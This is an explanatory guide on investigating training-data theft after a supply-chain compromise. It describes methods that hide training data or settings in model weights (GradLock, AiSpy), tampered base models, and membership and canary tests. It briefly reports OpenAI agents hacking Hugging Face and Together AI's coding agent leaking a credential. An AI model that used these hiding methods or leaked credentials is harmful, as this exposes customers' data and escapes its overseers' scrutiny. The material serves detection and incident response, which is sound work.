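In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported that more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code and data had been public for over two months. Some contained Hugging Face access keys, which the company had revoked in July. Hugging Face said it already had copies of this material but hadn't known about the list of links that led to it. Swarm traces also reported that data left through name lookups, which flow logs can miss.

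Delinea also reports that the agents used temporary cloud credentials from IP addresses at two outside hosting companies. If they read any cloud storage that way, Hugging Face's flow logs would not have recorded it.

The logs may be missing some traffic inside the company's network. The agents used a stolen key to add 181 devices to its private network, which runs on software from Tailscale. An intruder controls what such a device records about itself, but Tailscale points out that its flow logs come from both ends of a connection. If the device at one end stops logging, the machine at the other end still has a record, unless the intruder controls that machine too.

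## Checking whether data left inside a model

Companies often send trained models to places where they would never send the training data. The example company's model has 7 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some customers' details could leave inside those weights even if nobody copied a shard of the training data. This could happen if a thief stole a checkpoint, or if malicious code hid conversations in the model before the company published it.

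### When a thief has a checkpoint but not the dataset

A stolen checkpoint usually exposes some training data, though probably a small part of it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, and extraction as getting the model to reproduce them. The usual test prompts the model with 50 tokens of a training text and counts a success if the model outputs exactly the next 50. An email address is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a model could show no extraction on this test and still reveal customers' email addresses.

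Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the risk that a fine-tuned model reveals short secrets. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on data in which each email address or phone number appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the answer. They recovered almost none of the secrets that appeared once. At ten copies, they recovered 64% from Llama-3.2-1B and 88% from Gemma-2-2B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B. The rate for Gemma-3-1B reached 62% only at 50 copies.

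On these figures, the customers most at risk are those whose details recur, such as a business whose email signature appears in hundreds of conversations. But repetition can be a poor guide. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used about 26,000 German hospital discharge summaries and models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Exact recoveries were rare. Given the preceding text, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters completed only 8 names correctly. The original model completed 13 without ever having seen these private records, so a correct name can be a lucky guess.

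The two studies probably differ because Noor and colleagues trained their models to output personal details, whereas the names in the hospital records appeared only in the input. A checker should find out which parts of each conversation the company's training job trained the model to produce. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that some popular fine-tuning tools train on the user's messages as well as the replies by default.

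Extraction also depends on what the thief already knows. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on called an adapter, were highly resistant to extraction. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA but still got high extraction rates. They supplied the text before each secret, while the earlier tests started from an empty prompt. The situation of a thief who has only the checkpoint is closer to the empty-prompt tests, although phrases such as "you can reach me at" are easy to guess.

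If a checkpoint was stolen, the company should run its own extraction test on a sample of sensitive values, trying each prompt several times. It should also test a comparison group of similar conversations that were not in the model's training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that a capable model can copy text from its prompt whether or not it trained on that text, so a high success rate on training data proves little without the comparison.

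Checks that take less work are a poor substitute. The best statistical score that Noor and colleagues tried ranked an extractable secret above a non-extractable one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Teams also use validation loss, the model's error on data held back from training, to decide when to stop training. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that stopping at the lowest validation loss removed much of the memorisation but protected rare, unpredictable values least. Memorisation was also stronger with small datasets and high learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each training step adjusts the weights).

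Even a careful extraction test gives only a minimum for how much training data a thief could recover, because a thief with the weights can make unlimited attempts and train the model further. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning made ChatGPT output pieces of New York Times articles that it had memorised earlier. The company should therefore report the checkpoint as stolen, list the values it managed to extract, and say that others may be recoverable.

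The organization could say more about whether data left inside its model if it had trained the model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the training. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to extract secrets from models trained this way, and none succeeded. However, the protection lowered Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another to 47%, compared with 79% after ordinary training.

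### When someone tampered with the training

An attacker who tampers with training code can choose which records a model carries. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrates this with a tampered training toolkit called GradLock. It writes training images into part of the model's final layers before training starts, then prevents training from changing those weights. The other weights adapt around them. When the victim publishes the model, the thief downloads it like any other user and reads the images from the weights. The training machine sends nothing unusual, so even perfect network records would not show the theft.

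Kim and colleagues hid 100 images of 64 by 64 pixels in each model, taken from collections of handwritten digits, everyday objects and faces. They recovered nearly exact copies in under a second. The models' accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points, which few teams would notice. The hidden images became noisy or lost some colour when the researchers compressed the models, trained them further or removed 30% of their weights, but remained recognisable.

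The study used small image classifiers, so it doesn't establish that the method would work as well on a large language model. Text may be harder to hide this way, because a blurred face can still identify someone while a card number with two wrong digits is useless. The researchers acknowledge that rearranging the weights could prevent recovery and that a rigorous statistical audit might detect the tampering. In models with narrow final layers, accuracy fell by more than 7 points, which a team would probably notice.

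*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), another demonstration from July, works on language models but leaks far less. It uses a malicious extension for the runtime, the software that carries out a model's computations, to record training settings such as the learning rate and hide them in the finished weights. The researchers recovered the settings without error in all 57 training runs they tested, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another version teaches the model to answer certain ordinary-looking questions with code words, so an attacker without the weights can learn the settings from nine queries.

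The hidden message was 14 bits long, too short to hold two letters of plain text. AiSpy therefore isn't evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can secretly carry conversations. The settings may still be valuable, because finding good ones can take weeks of computing. A company that keeps them secret should record them as a separate possible loss.

The starting model can be malicious even if all the training code is clean. Zhang and colleagues tampered with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples, as a victim would. They recovered as many as 76.3% of the users' questions in the training data word for word, and 94.9% when they knew how the questions began. They only had to query the fine-tuned models, so keeping the weights private wouldn't have stopped the attack.

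### How much a model can carry

Hiding one bit in each parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model would store 875 MB, enough for about 22,000 of the example company's conversations, or 0.4% of the dataset. Compressing the text to a third of its size would raise the number to about 66,000. If the thief obtained all six checkpoints from the exposure window, each could hold a different batch of conversations.

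This is a useful upper limit, but it depends on how the thief uses the weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter in ordinary training. AiSpy stores far less because it spreads each bit over 1,024 weights so that the message survives later changes. The table applies these figures to a model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each.

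| How the weights hold the data | Bits per parameter | Total | Conversations, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit of every weight, leaving no working model | 16 | 14 GB | 350,000 |
| Memorisation in ordinary training | About 3.6 | 3.2 GB | 79,000 |
| One hidden bit in every weight | 1 | 875 MB | 22,000 |
| One hidden bit per 1,024 weights, as in AiSpy | 0.001 | 0.85 MB | 21 |

A single model of this size therefore can't have carried the whole dataset. Even if all of its weights were used to store compressed data, they would hold only about a sixth of the conversations. The memorisation figure is a rough extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their capacity with random data. Text from the base model's original training will also take up much of this model's capacity.

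An adapter can carry much less because it is smaller. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits per parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 40 million parameters could store 10 MB, or about 250 conversations.

These limits apply to exact copies, and a thief who accepts approximate images can take many more. In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) hid 99 brain scans, each with 153 slices, in a 30 MB model. They stored a compact description of each slice and used a separate image generator to fill in the detail. A company that trains on images therefore can't use the size of its original files to work out how many images a model could hide.

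### Checking a model trained during the exposure window

The company should keep the model private until it has finished these checks. The quickest is to compare the hashes of everything the job used, including its packages, container image, training scripts and base model, with the publishers' lists or a copy saved before the compromise. A mismatch identifies a file that someone changed. Files that match can still be malicious if the publisher released them that way, as happened in October when LiteLLM's own release system published the malicious version. A hash check also can't detect a base model that was malicious from the start, or code that ran only in memory.

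Investigators then read the code that ran, using the captured disk rather than the public repository. They look for anything that reads training records while setting up the model, or that changes weights outside the normal training step. GradLock was hidden in a helper function that appeared to set the model's starting values. Kim and colleagues gave the tampered code to 30 software students as coursework. Five tried to inspect it, and one found the malicious part, with help from an AI code-review tool. The study also reports that 93.3% ran the code without examining it, which is inconsistent with five having tried to inspect it. The students knew little about deep learning, so the result is weak evidence about professional reviewers, but it suggests assigning someone to read the helper files.

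Reading the code can miss compiled components and anything the attackers sent through a back door and later deleted. The example company therefore can't rule out tampering just because the payload used against it was built only to collect credentials.

To examine the weights, investigators first check the size of the file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 GB, but the company's checkpoints are 15 GB. The extra 1 GB could hold 25,000 conversations, so investigators have to find out what it contains. They find records the job needs to resume after a failure, which the version prepared for publication leaves out.

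Size checks don't detect data hidden within the weights. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) studies how a thief could hide compressed medical images in an exported model, including in the least significant bits of its weights. Those bits look random in a clean model, and so does encrypted data, so a statistical test may not distinguish them. Destroying such data is easier than finding it. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model again before export. Setting the least significant bits to zero also removes anything stored in them. These treatments don't always work. The scans that Thellier and colleagues hid in a model survived further training, removal of 40% of the weights and compression to 4 bits per weight, though with some loss of quality. AiSpy's message survived 200 further rounds of training.

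Statistical checks work best with a clean model for comparison. Kim and colleagues trained 30 clean and 30 tampered models and found that their weights had largely similar statistics, so they consider such audits impractical. But their own figures show that tampering halved the standard deviation of the weights in models trained on everyday objects, which a checker with clean versions might well notice.

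A company that fine-tunes an existing model has an advantage because it can subtract the base model's weights from its own and look for unusually large or patterned changes. It can also look for weights that stay exactly the same from one checkpoint to the next, as GradLock's do. Unchanged weights can have innocent explanations too, since teams often freeze layers and rounding can erase very small changes.

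Detectors designed for language models also need a clean reference. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) tested two of them on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with hidden payloads, using the base model to establish what was normal. In one set of tests, each detector missed a model that the other caught, so running more than one is worthwhile. A malicious base model would be a misleading reference.

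The company can also retrain the model from clean dependencies and compare the results. It should use separate machines, because a compromised runtime could put the hidden data back. One run of three nine-hour epochs takes 27 hours. Three runs would take 81 hours and give a rough idea of normal variation.

Two training runs rarely produce identical weights, even when neither has been tampered with. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The processors in a training machine don't always finish in the same order, and the tiny differences grow as training repeats these sums. The runs may also shuffle the data differently, and replacing the poisoned package changes at least one software version. Rahaman and colleagues add that runtimes rearrange the computation to suit the hardware and software version, so there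 is no standard record of the computation that should have run. Some teams can make their runs exactly repeatable by holding all of these factors constant, though this usually slows training. For those teams, any difference between runs would be worth investigating.

Other teams have to compare how the models behave, which can easily miss a small payload. In the AiSpy experiments, hiding the settings changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by at most 0.0024, while the standard deviation between ordinary runs was between 0.2 and 1.3. Retraining is still worthwhile because the company can publish the retrained model with more confidence, provided the base model and the data are clean too.

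If the company has already published the suspect model, it should withdraw the model while the checks continue, save a copy for investigators, and ask the host who downloaded it. Withdrawal prevents new downloads, but anyone who already has a copy can still read whatever is hidden inside. Other people may also have published compressed or modified versions, which the company would have to find separately. If customers can only query the model, the company should suspend access and keep the query logs, because attacks like Zhang and colleagues' need only the model's answers.

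The example company had not yet published its model or opened it to queries, but the stolen model-platform token gave access to private checkpoints until hour 69. The platform's records show that the account last downloaded a file a week before the poisoned package ran, and the platform confirms that the records cover every kind of download. The company can therefore conclude that nobody used the token to take a checkpoint. It restricts the suspect checkpoints to investigators and trains a replacement model on clean machines.

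## Using thieves' claims, recovered files and planted markers

A company that kept no log of object reads can still learn that its training data was taken if the data turns up elsewhere. The evidence may be a sample from an extortionist, a collection of stolen files, or an alert triggered by a fake record the company planted in its data. This evidence needs careful checking because thieves exaggerate and the same data may have leaked by an unrelated route.

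### Testing a thief's sample

Suppose someone emails the example company a week after the compromise, claims to hold all 6 million conversations and attaches 200 of them. Responders should save the message and attachment unchanged, record their hashes, and open them only on an isolated machine, because they could contain malicious code.

Investigators then check whether the records are real by looking for them in every version of the dataset. Comparing keyed hashes of individual conversations makes this quick. Thieves often convert data to another format, which changes the hashes, so investigators may have to recompute them from the message text alone. Searching for distinctive phrases will find records that the thief shortened. Realistic wording is very weak evidence that records are real, because a language model can write convincing support conversations, and a forger can take real customers'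 names from an older breach.

If the records are real, details that exist in only one or two copies can reveal which copy the thief took.

| Detail in the sample | Likely source at the example company |
|---|---|
| Abusive messages, which the cleaning step removed | Raw export, or a backup of it |
| Card numbers, which version B no longer contains | Version A or the raw export |
| People's ratings, or a labelling firm's task numbers | Labelling firm |
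| Exactly the first and last five rows of a table | Notebook |
| Conversations paired with test outputs from the model | Experiment tracker |

The absence of a detail is much less informative. If 1% of the conversations in version A contain a card number, a random sample of 200 would include about two on average, but 13% of such samples would include none. Thieves also choose which records to show, so their samples may not be random.

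The theft can't have happened before the newest conversation in the sample, but it could have happened long after, because the thief may have taken an old dataset. If someone posted the same records before the poisoned package ran, those records got out some other way. File dates are weak evidence because a thief can set them to anything.

Investigators also have to rule out older leaks and public sources. They search the web, public code repositories, published datasets and collections from past breaches, and ask suppliers about earlier incidents. Customers sometimes post their own support conversations to get help or complain. Short genuine passages could also have come from querying a model trained on the data.

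In the example, 188 of the 200 conversations match nothing the company ever stored, and customers had posted the other 12 on a public help forum. The sample therefore gives the company no reason to believe the claim. The sender could still have stolen data that was left out of the sample, so the company's conclusion still depends on its own records.

A genuine sample proves only that the thief has those records. To test a claim to have the whole dataset, the company could pick 20 of the 480 shards at random, send the thief a fresh random string, and ask for the hash of each shard joined to that string. Someone who had stolen only the manifest couldn't answer, because its hashes were computed without the string. A thief with half the shards would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right. If all 20 are right, the company can be 95% confident that the thief has at least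 about 86% of the shards.

The test reveals no data, but the company should consult lawyers and the police before answering an extortionist at all. A refusal proves nothing, and neither does a wrong answer, since a thief who had converted the files to another format would also fail.

### The claims about Mercor

Mercor, the training-data supplier, faced a much larger claim. On 30 March 2026, six days after the malicious LiteLLM releases, someone on Telegram offered to sell 4 TB of Mercor's databases, source code, and customer and employee data, according to ClaimDepot, a site about class actions. The extortion gang Lapsus$ also said it had Mercor's data. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported the gang's figure as hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*,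 reported it as up to four terabytes. Nobody outside the gang has published a measurement that would show which figure is right.

Lapsus$ published samples on its leak site. Nolan, citing TechCrunch, lists what appeared to be Slack data, along with internal ticketing information and two videos that purportedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. The samples fit what Mercor is known to hold. TechInformed found that Mercor's help pages mention Slack and say that the company stores interview recordings and transcripts, but a forger could have read those pages too. The contractors in the videos could give better evidence by saying whether and when the conversations took place. None of the reported samples was a customer's training dataset, which Mercor's clients had most reason to worry about.

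In early April Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise and that outside experts were investigating. TechInformed reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the incident was connected to the Lapsus$ claims, or whether anyone had accessed, exfiltrated or misused customer or contractor data. Mercor therefore had not confirmed that the gang's data came from the LiteLLM compromise. A connection was plausible because researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP, the group behind the compromise, had begun working with Lapsus$.

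The first complaint described in ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* dates from 1 April and alleges that the attack exposed the data of more than 40,000 people. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions by 22 April. SC Media cites a court document stating that the breach led to the exfiltration of personal information and that Meta paused its work with Mercor.

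No court had tested the allegations in these filings, and some may repeat press reports. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm that sued on 21 April, attributes its figure of several terabytes to "public reporting and allegations in filed litigation". A responder who found the 4 TB claim in a news story, a complaint and a law firm's website could easily count three sources when the only source was the thief.

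Mercor announced the end of its investigation on 25 June (Mercor, 2026). It said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, that no employee data was affected, and that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. It found no evidence of fraudulent use and began notifying the affected experts that day. It also said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months, which is compatible with Meta having paused its work earlier.

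The statement doesn't establish how much data was stolen. The 40,000 people in the first complaint would be 0.8% of five million, so that allegation and Mercor's "very limited subset" could both be true. "Affected" might mean that data was exfiltrated or only that it was exposed. The statement contradicts the Telegram seller about employee data, but it doesn't mention Lapsus$, the samples or the 4 TB.

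Public evidence does not yet show whether anyone took customers' training data from Mercor. The customers may know more, since Mercor says it gave each of them company-specific findings.

### The stolen files that surfaced in August

In August 2026 two security companies reported on files that the thieves had collected during the March campaign. The Hacker News reports that CloudSEK obtained material built from roughly 434,000 files, through what the company called confidential intelligence sources, and published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organizations. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026), Hudson Rock found a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files. Of these, 118,829 were dumps from runners, the machines that carry out build jobs, and Hudson Rock linked them to 2,488 business domains. The totals are so close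 that both companies are probably describing the same collection, so their reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

The 434,000 files came from a smaller number of victims, because a single organization can run hundreds of build jobs a day. Hudson Rock's figures average 48 dumps per domain. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that its total counts captured files and exfiltration events. One file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, but CloudSEK wouldn't present the total as a number of jobs because it had not removed duplicates. The headline of CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* still refers to more than 434,000 build pipelines. eSecurity Planet also mentions another report's estimate of 195 TB, but that is more than 1,200 times the size of Hudson Rock's archive, so the two figures can hardly measure the same thing.

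CloudSEK matched files to organizations mainly by the machine identities and code contributors' email domains in the captured build environments. A high-confidence match required the organization's own domain, while a code repository's name was enough only for medium confidence. CloudSEK also identified the owner separately from the logs and withheld the match if the two results disagreed. The procedure is sensible, but its error rate is unknown. CloudSEK would not say whether it had contacted the organizations before publishing or whether any had disputed their inclusion.

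Even a correct match shows only that thieves captured a file from one of the organization's build jobs, possibly with working keys inside. It doesn't prove a breach of the organization's systems, because someone may have revoked the keys before anyone used them. CloudSEK warned that its figures "describe reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that every listed organization was compromised. The archive is also far too small to contain many training datasets. It averages about 60 MB per domain, while the example company's data alone would take up around 80 GB compressed. A listed company therefore has to go back to its access logs to find out what anyone did with the stolen keys.

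A company can use the dates in the collection to correct its estimate of when it was exposed. The records run from 18:05 UTC on 19 March to 20:09 UTC on 24 March, according to an analysis by the security firm SOCRadar quoted in CPO Magazine. The malicious LiteLLM releases did not appear until 10:39 UTC on 24 March, so most of that period belongs to the earlier compromise of Trivy. A company that never installed LiteLLM may therefore still be in the collection, and one that dated its exposure from the LiteLLM releases may have been exposed four days earlier.

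An organisation missing from the list may still have had credentials stolen. Some stolen credentials came with no email address, domain or server name, so CloudSEK couldn't link them to anyone, and it withheld matches when its two checks disagreed. The collection also stops on the evening of 24 March, but one of the malicious LiteLLM versions ran every time Python started until someone removed it, so a machine that first ran the payload on 25 March would not appear.

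A company on the list should ask for its own files. The files can show which credentials the payload actually collected, so the company doesn't have to rely on an estimate, and can reveal any it forgot to revoke. The company should not wait for signs that criminals are trading the credentials. CPO Magazine reports CloudSEK's finding that they weren't circulating on underground markets, but also newer information that people were trading them on Telegram.

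### Canaries in training data

A canary is a unique fake record, link or credential that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Examples include a web address that appears nowhere else, an email address that should never receive mail, and a real cloud key that opens only an empty account. A company that plants canaries in its training data can sometimes detect a theft that happened outside its own network.

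The company has to plant the canaries before the theft. It writes fake conversations that resemble the others, gives each a different secret, and keeps a private register of where it put them. It should add them after the cleaning step, which might otherwise remove them as passwords or spam, and then check that they are still there. Each supplier should receive its own set, so that the company can tell from an alarm whose copy leaked. This doesn't work for copies that software makes automatically, such as the cache on the example company's training machine, which would contain the same canaries as the main bucket.

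If the example company planted one canary in each of its 480 shards, it would add 480 records to 6 million, too few to harm the model. A thief who took any complete shard would also take a canary. A random 1% sample of all conversations would contain about five canaries on average, with a 99.2% chance of at least one. If the company planted only ten canaries in the whole dataset, a 1% sample would miss all of them 90% of the time.

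An alarm proves that a person or a program obtained the secret, and if the secret existed in only one copy of the data, that copy or something made from it was the source. The company still has to rule out legitimate activity, such as staff at a labelling firm clicking on a link or a security scanner testing a key it finds. A trained model could also repeat a link to a user, though this is least likely if each canary appears in only one record. The alarm shows when someone used the secret, which may be long after the theft.

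How soon a planted marker triggers an alert depends on what the thief wants. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes attackers who wanted free use of AI models. Over six days they stole 53 canary Amazon credentials from decoy servers and tried each within ten seconds. A thief who wants conversations to train a model may never test a key or open a link.

Untriggered canaries are therefore weak evidence that the data is safe. Planting more makes it more likely that stolen data contains one, but a thief may never use it. The example company had planted none before the poisoned package ran, so it doesn't have even this evidence. It could still add canaries to its new dataset in case a thief has kept access that responders missed.

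### The Dragos experiment

Between July and November 2026, the industrial-security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks*, by its chief research officer (Moore, 2026), reports that the project uncovered three breached providers, as well as services that ignored settings meant to stop them from keeping prompts. The experiment is useful evidence of what canaries can detect, although most of the prompts were only passing through the services, rather than being stored as a training dataset would be.

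Each prompt contained its own secrets, including web links and working Amazon keys for empty accounts with full logging. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos could trace every attempted use to the prompt, model, routing service and privacy setting. It also put image links in its requests, so any system that fetched an image revealed its address and when it did so. Dragos sent slightly faulty requests too, and the resulting error messages identified companies further along the route. It traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

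The three breached hosting providers didn't know about the intrusions until Dragos told them. The earliest intrusion began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request to one provider, so each stolen key could be traced to its source. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

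Dragos also learned from the alarms that secrets from two of the providers had turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably breached both. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attacker tested some keys within hours, then listed storage buckets and searched for more secrets, making tens of thousands of requests to Amazon.

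Dragos had evidence only that its own prompts were copied, but the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that the attackers almost certainly copied those too. That seems right for the October windows, when the attacker copied every test request, but it doesn't establish which customers were affected or what data each lost.

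Many alarms involved no break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered models at very low prices and logged customers' prompts. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab, which it didn't name, had fetched the links from more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked with instructions not to collect or keep data. Someone posted one of these links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

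The same results show how often a canary can fail. The lab's system received every prompt sent to its models, yet nearly half of them led to no visit. Dragos's count of three breached providers is therefore a minimum, because an attacker who copied prompts without using the secrets would have raised no alarm.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, responded on 22 November by removing three providers from its platform. It also took 125 access points, run by those providers and other companies, off its list of access points that keep no data. Constantin notes that some of these removals were only precautions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that were breached.

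Three providers have publicly described their own incidents. The one closest to a theft of training data happened at Together AI, which runs models for other companies. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers submitted in June and July, and Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) gives the details. The company had stored samples of the prompts for testing in a private repository on Hugging Face. Its AI coding agent accidentally published a credential for that repository, and an intruder used it to download the samples, search them for passwords and keys, and test the ones they found. Five of the credentials the intruder tested were Dragos canaries.

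Those five alarms show that the intruder had at least five of the stored prompts. Dragos didn't begin sending prompts until July, so these five prompts can't have come from the samples that Together AI collected on 24 June. The company says it understands that the samples have since been deleted. Canaries can't confirm the deletion, because a hidden copy wouldn't set off an alarm either.

The other two incidents show that an alarm can have very different causes. Phala reported that an attacker had taken over a server and could read requests as the server processed them. At Novita, a routing error sent some requests to the company that had developed the model, where outsiders may have read or stored them. A canary in one of those misdirected requests could have raised an alarm even with no intruder.

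### Testing whether another model learned the data

A company that suspects a competitor trained a model on its missing data can run a membership-inference test. The test tries to determine whether a particular record was in the model's training data, usually by measuring whether the model predicts the record unusually well. These tests are unreliable for single records. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. In some apparent successes, the tests had instead detected that the training texts and the comparison texts came from different periods.

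Tests that need much more computing power do somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models for comparison. In practical settings, their tests still ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results may be better for a model fine-tuned for many passes on a small dataset.

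Dataset inference combines weak signals from many records. If a test flags 3% of the records a model trained on and 1% of those it did not, a single flagged record is weak evidence. But among 10,000 records, the test would flag about 300 if the competitor had used the data and about 100 if not, a difference far too large to be chance. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *LLM Dataset Inference* to distinguish training data from held-back data in several parts of a public collection, with no false positives. They counted a result as positive if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time, which is too lenient a threshold for accusing a competitor of using stolen data.

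The comparison also needs records that were certainly not in the suspect model's training data but otherwise resemble the missing ones. The example company's evaluation set may not qualify, because a thief may have taken it too. The theft can't have included conversations recorded after it, but those mention newer products, which could produce a false positive. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the problem is more basic, because an accuser can't know the false-positive rate without seeing how the suspect model behaves when trained without the disputed data, and nobody outside the competitor can train that version.

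They propose using random canaries instead. The company writes 1,000 equally plausible random phrases, plants one chosen at random in its dataset, and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the dataset would have only a one in 1,000 chance of giving the planted phrase a higher probability than all the others. The test usually requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The model must also have memorised the phrase, which is unlikely if it appeared only once. Repeating it would help, but the thief might remove duplicates before training. Another sound form of proof is for the suspect model to reproduce a long private passage that was not available elsewhere and could not have been guessed.

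Even a reliable positive result can't show when the theft happened or how the data reached the competitor. The competitor may have bought it from a labelling firm, or trained its model on answers from the company's own model. A negative result doesn't rule out theft, because a thief who wants passwords or a ransom has no need to train a model.

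## Judging what an absence of traces is worth

Responders who find nothing suspicious in these checks still have to decide how strongly that suggests no data was stolen. In May 2026 OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data after a supply-chain attack on TanStack, an open-source library. NTD (2026) reported this under the headline *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library*. The headline may be right, but it follows from OpenAI's statement only if the company's logs would have shown a breach.

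The security company Rapid7 (2015) complained that "no evidence" can mean that investigators have plenty of logs and think a theft very unlikely, or that the company under investigation keeps no useful logs. Rapid7 would rather read "We have evidence that there was no compromise."

In its first notice in July 2026, Hugging Face reported that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, whereas it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages. A hash comparison can show that a package is clean, but it can't show that nobody copied a file, so a finding that no data was stolen has to rest on records of what people did.

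### When a missing trace counts

Forensic scientists also have to judge what it means when they find no fingerprints or DNA. *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, a commentary by Thompson and Scurich, defines negative evidence as the failure to find a trace after looking for it. It warns that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can mislead, because a failed search is sometimes informative. Evidence is missing, rather than negative, if nobody looked or reported the result. A company that finds no suspicious reads in a complete log has negative evidence, but if it never turned logging on, the evidence is missing.

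*More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which a man is accused of attacking a woman who spat on her attacker's T-shirt. Police arrest him 20 minutes later in the same shirt, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on it. Her saliva would probably be there if he had attacked her, so the result supports his denial. If he had changed his shirt straight after the attack, the absence of her saliva on the new one would not help the police decide whether he did it. Likewise, if logging was switched on only after the exposure window, the absence of traces in the log does not help investigators decide whether data was stolen during that window.

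In another version, everyone agrees that an attacker spat on the woman but not on whether it was this man or a stranger. Finding no foreign DNA on her shirt doesn't help, because either attacker was equally likely to leave none. A company whose data has turned up for sale can be in the same position. If its logs would have missed both a thief who used the poisoned package and a dishonest employee, finding no traces in them doesn't help the company decide which one to suspect.

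### Putting numbers on a clean result

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Here it takes three inputs: how likely a theft seemed before anyone read the logs, how often the logs would look clean after a theft, and how often they would look clean without one.

Suppose 1,000 companies ran the same poisoned package and thieves took training data from 300 of them. Before reading its logs, each company has a 30% probability of having lost data. The logs would catch 63% of thefts and give a false alarm at 5% of the companies that lost nothing. Of the 300 victims, 189 discover the theft and 111 see clean logs. Of the other 700, 35 get a false alarm and 665 see clean logs. So 776 companies have clean logs, and 111 of them, or 14%, have lost data. As a formula:

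P(theft | clean) = P(theft) × P(clean | theft) / P(clean) = (0.30 × 0.37) / (0.30 × 0.37 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.14

The vertical bar means "given", so P(clean | theft) is the probability of clean logs given that a theft happened.

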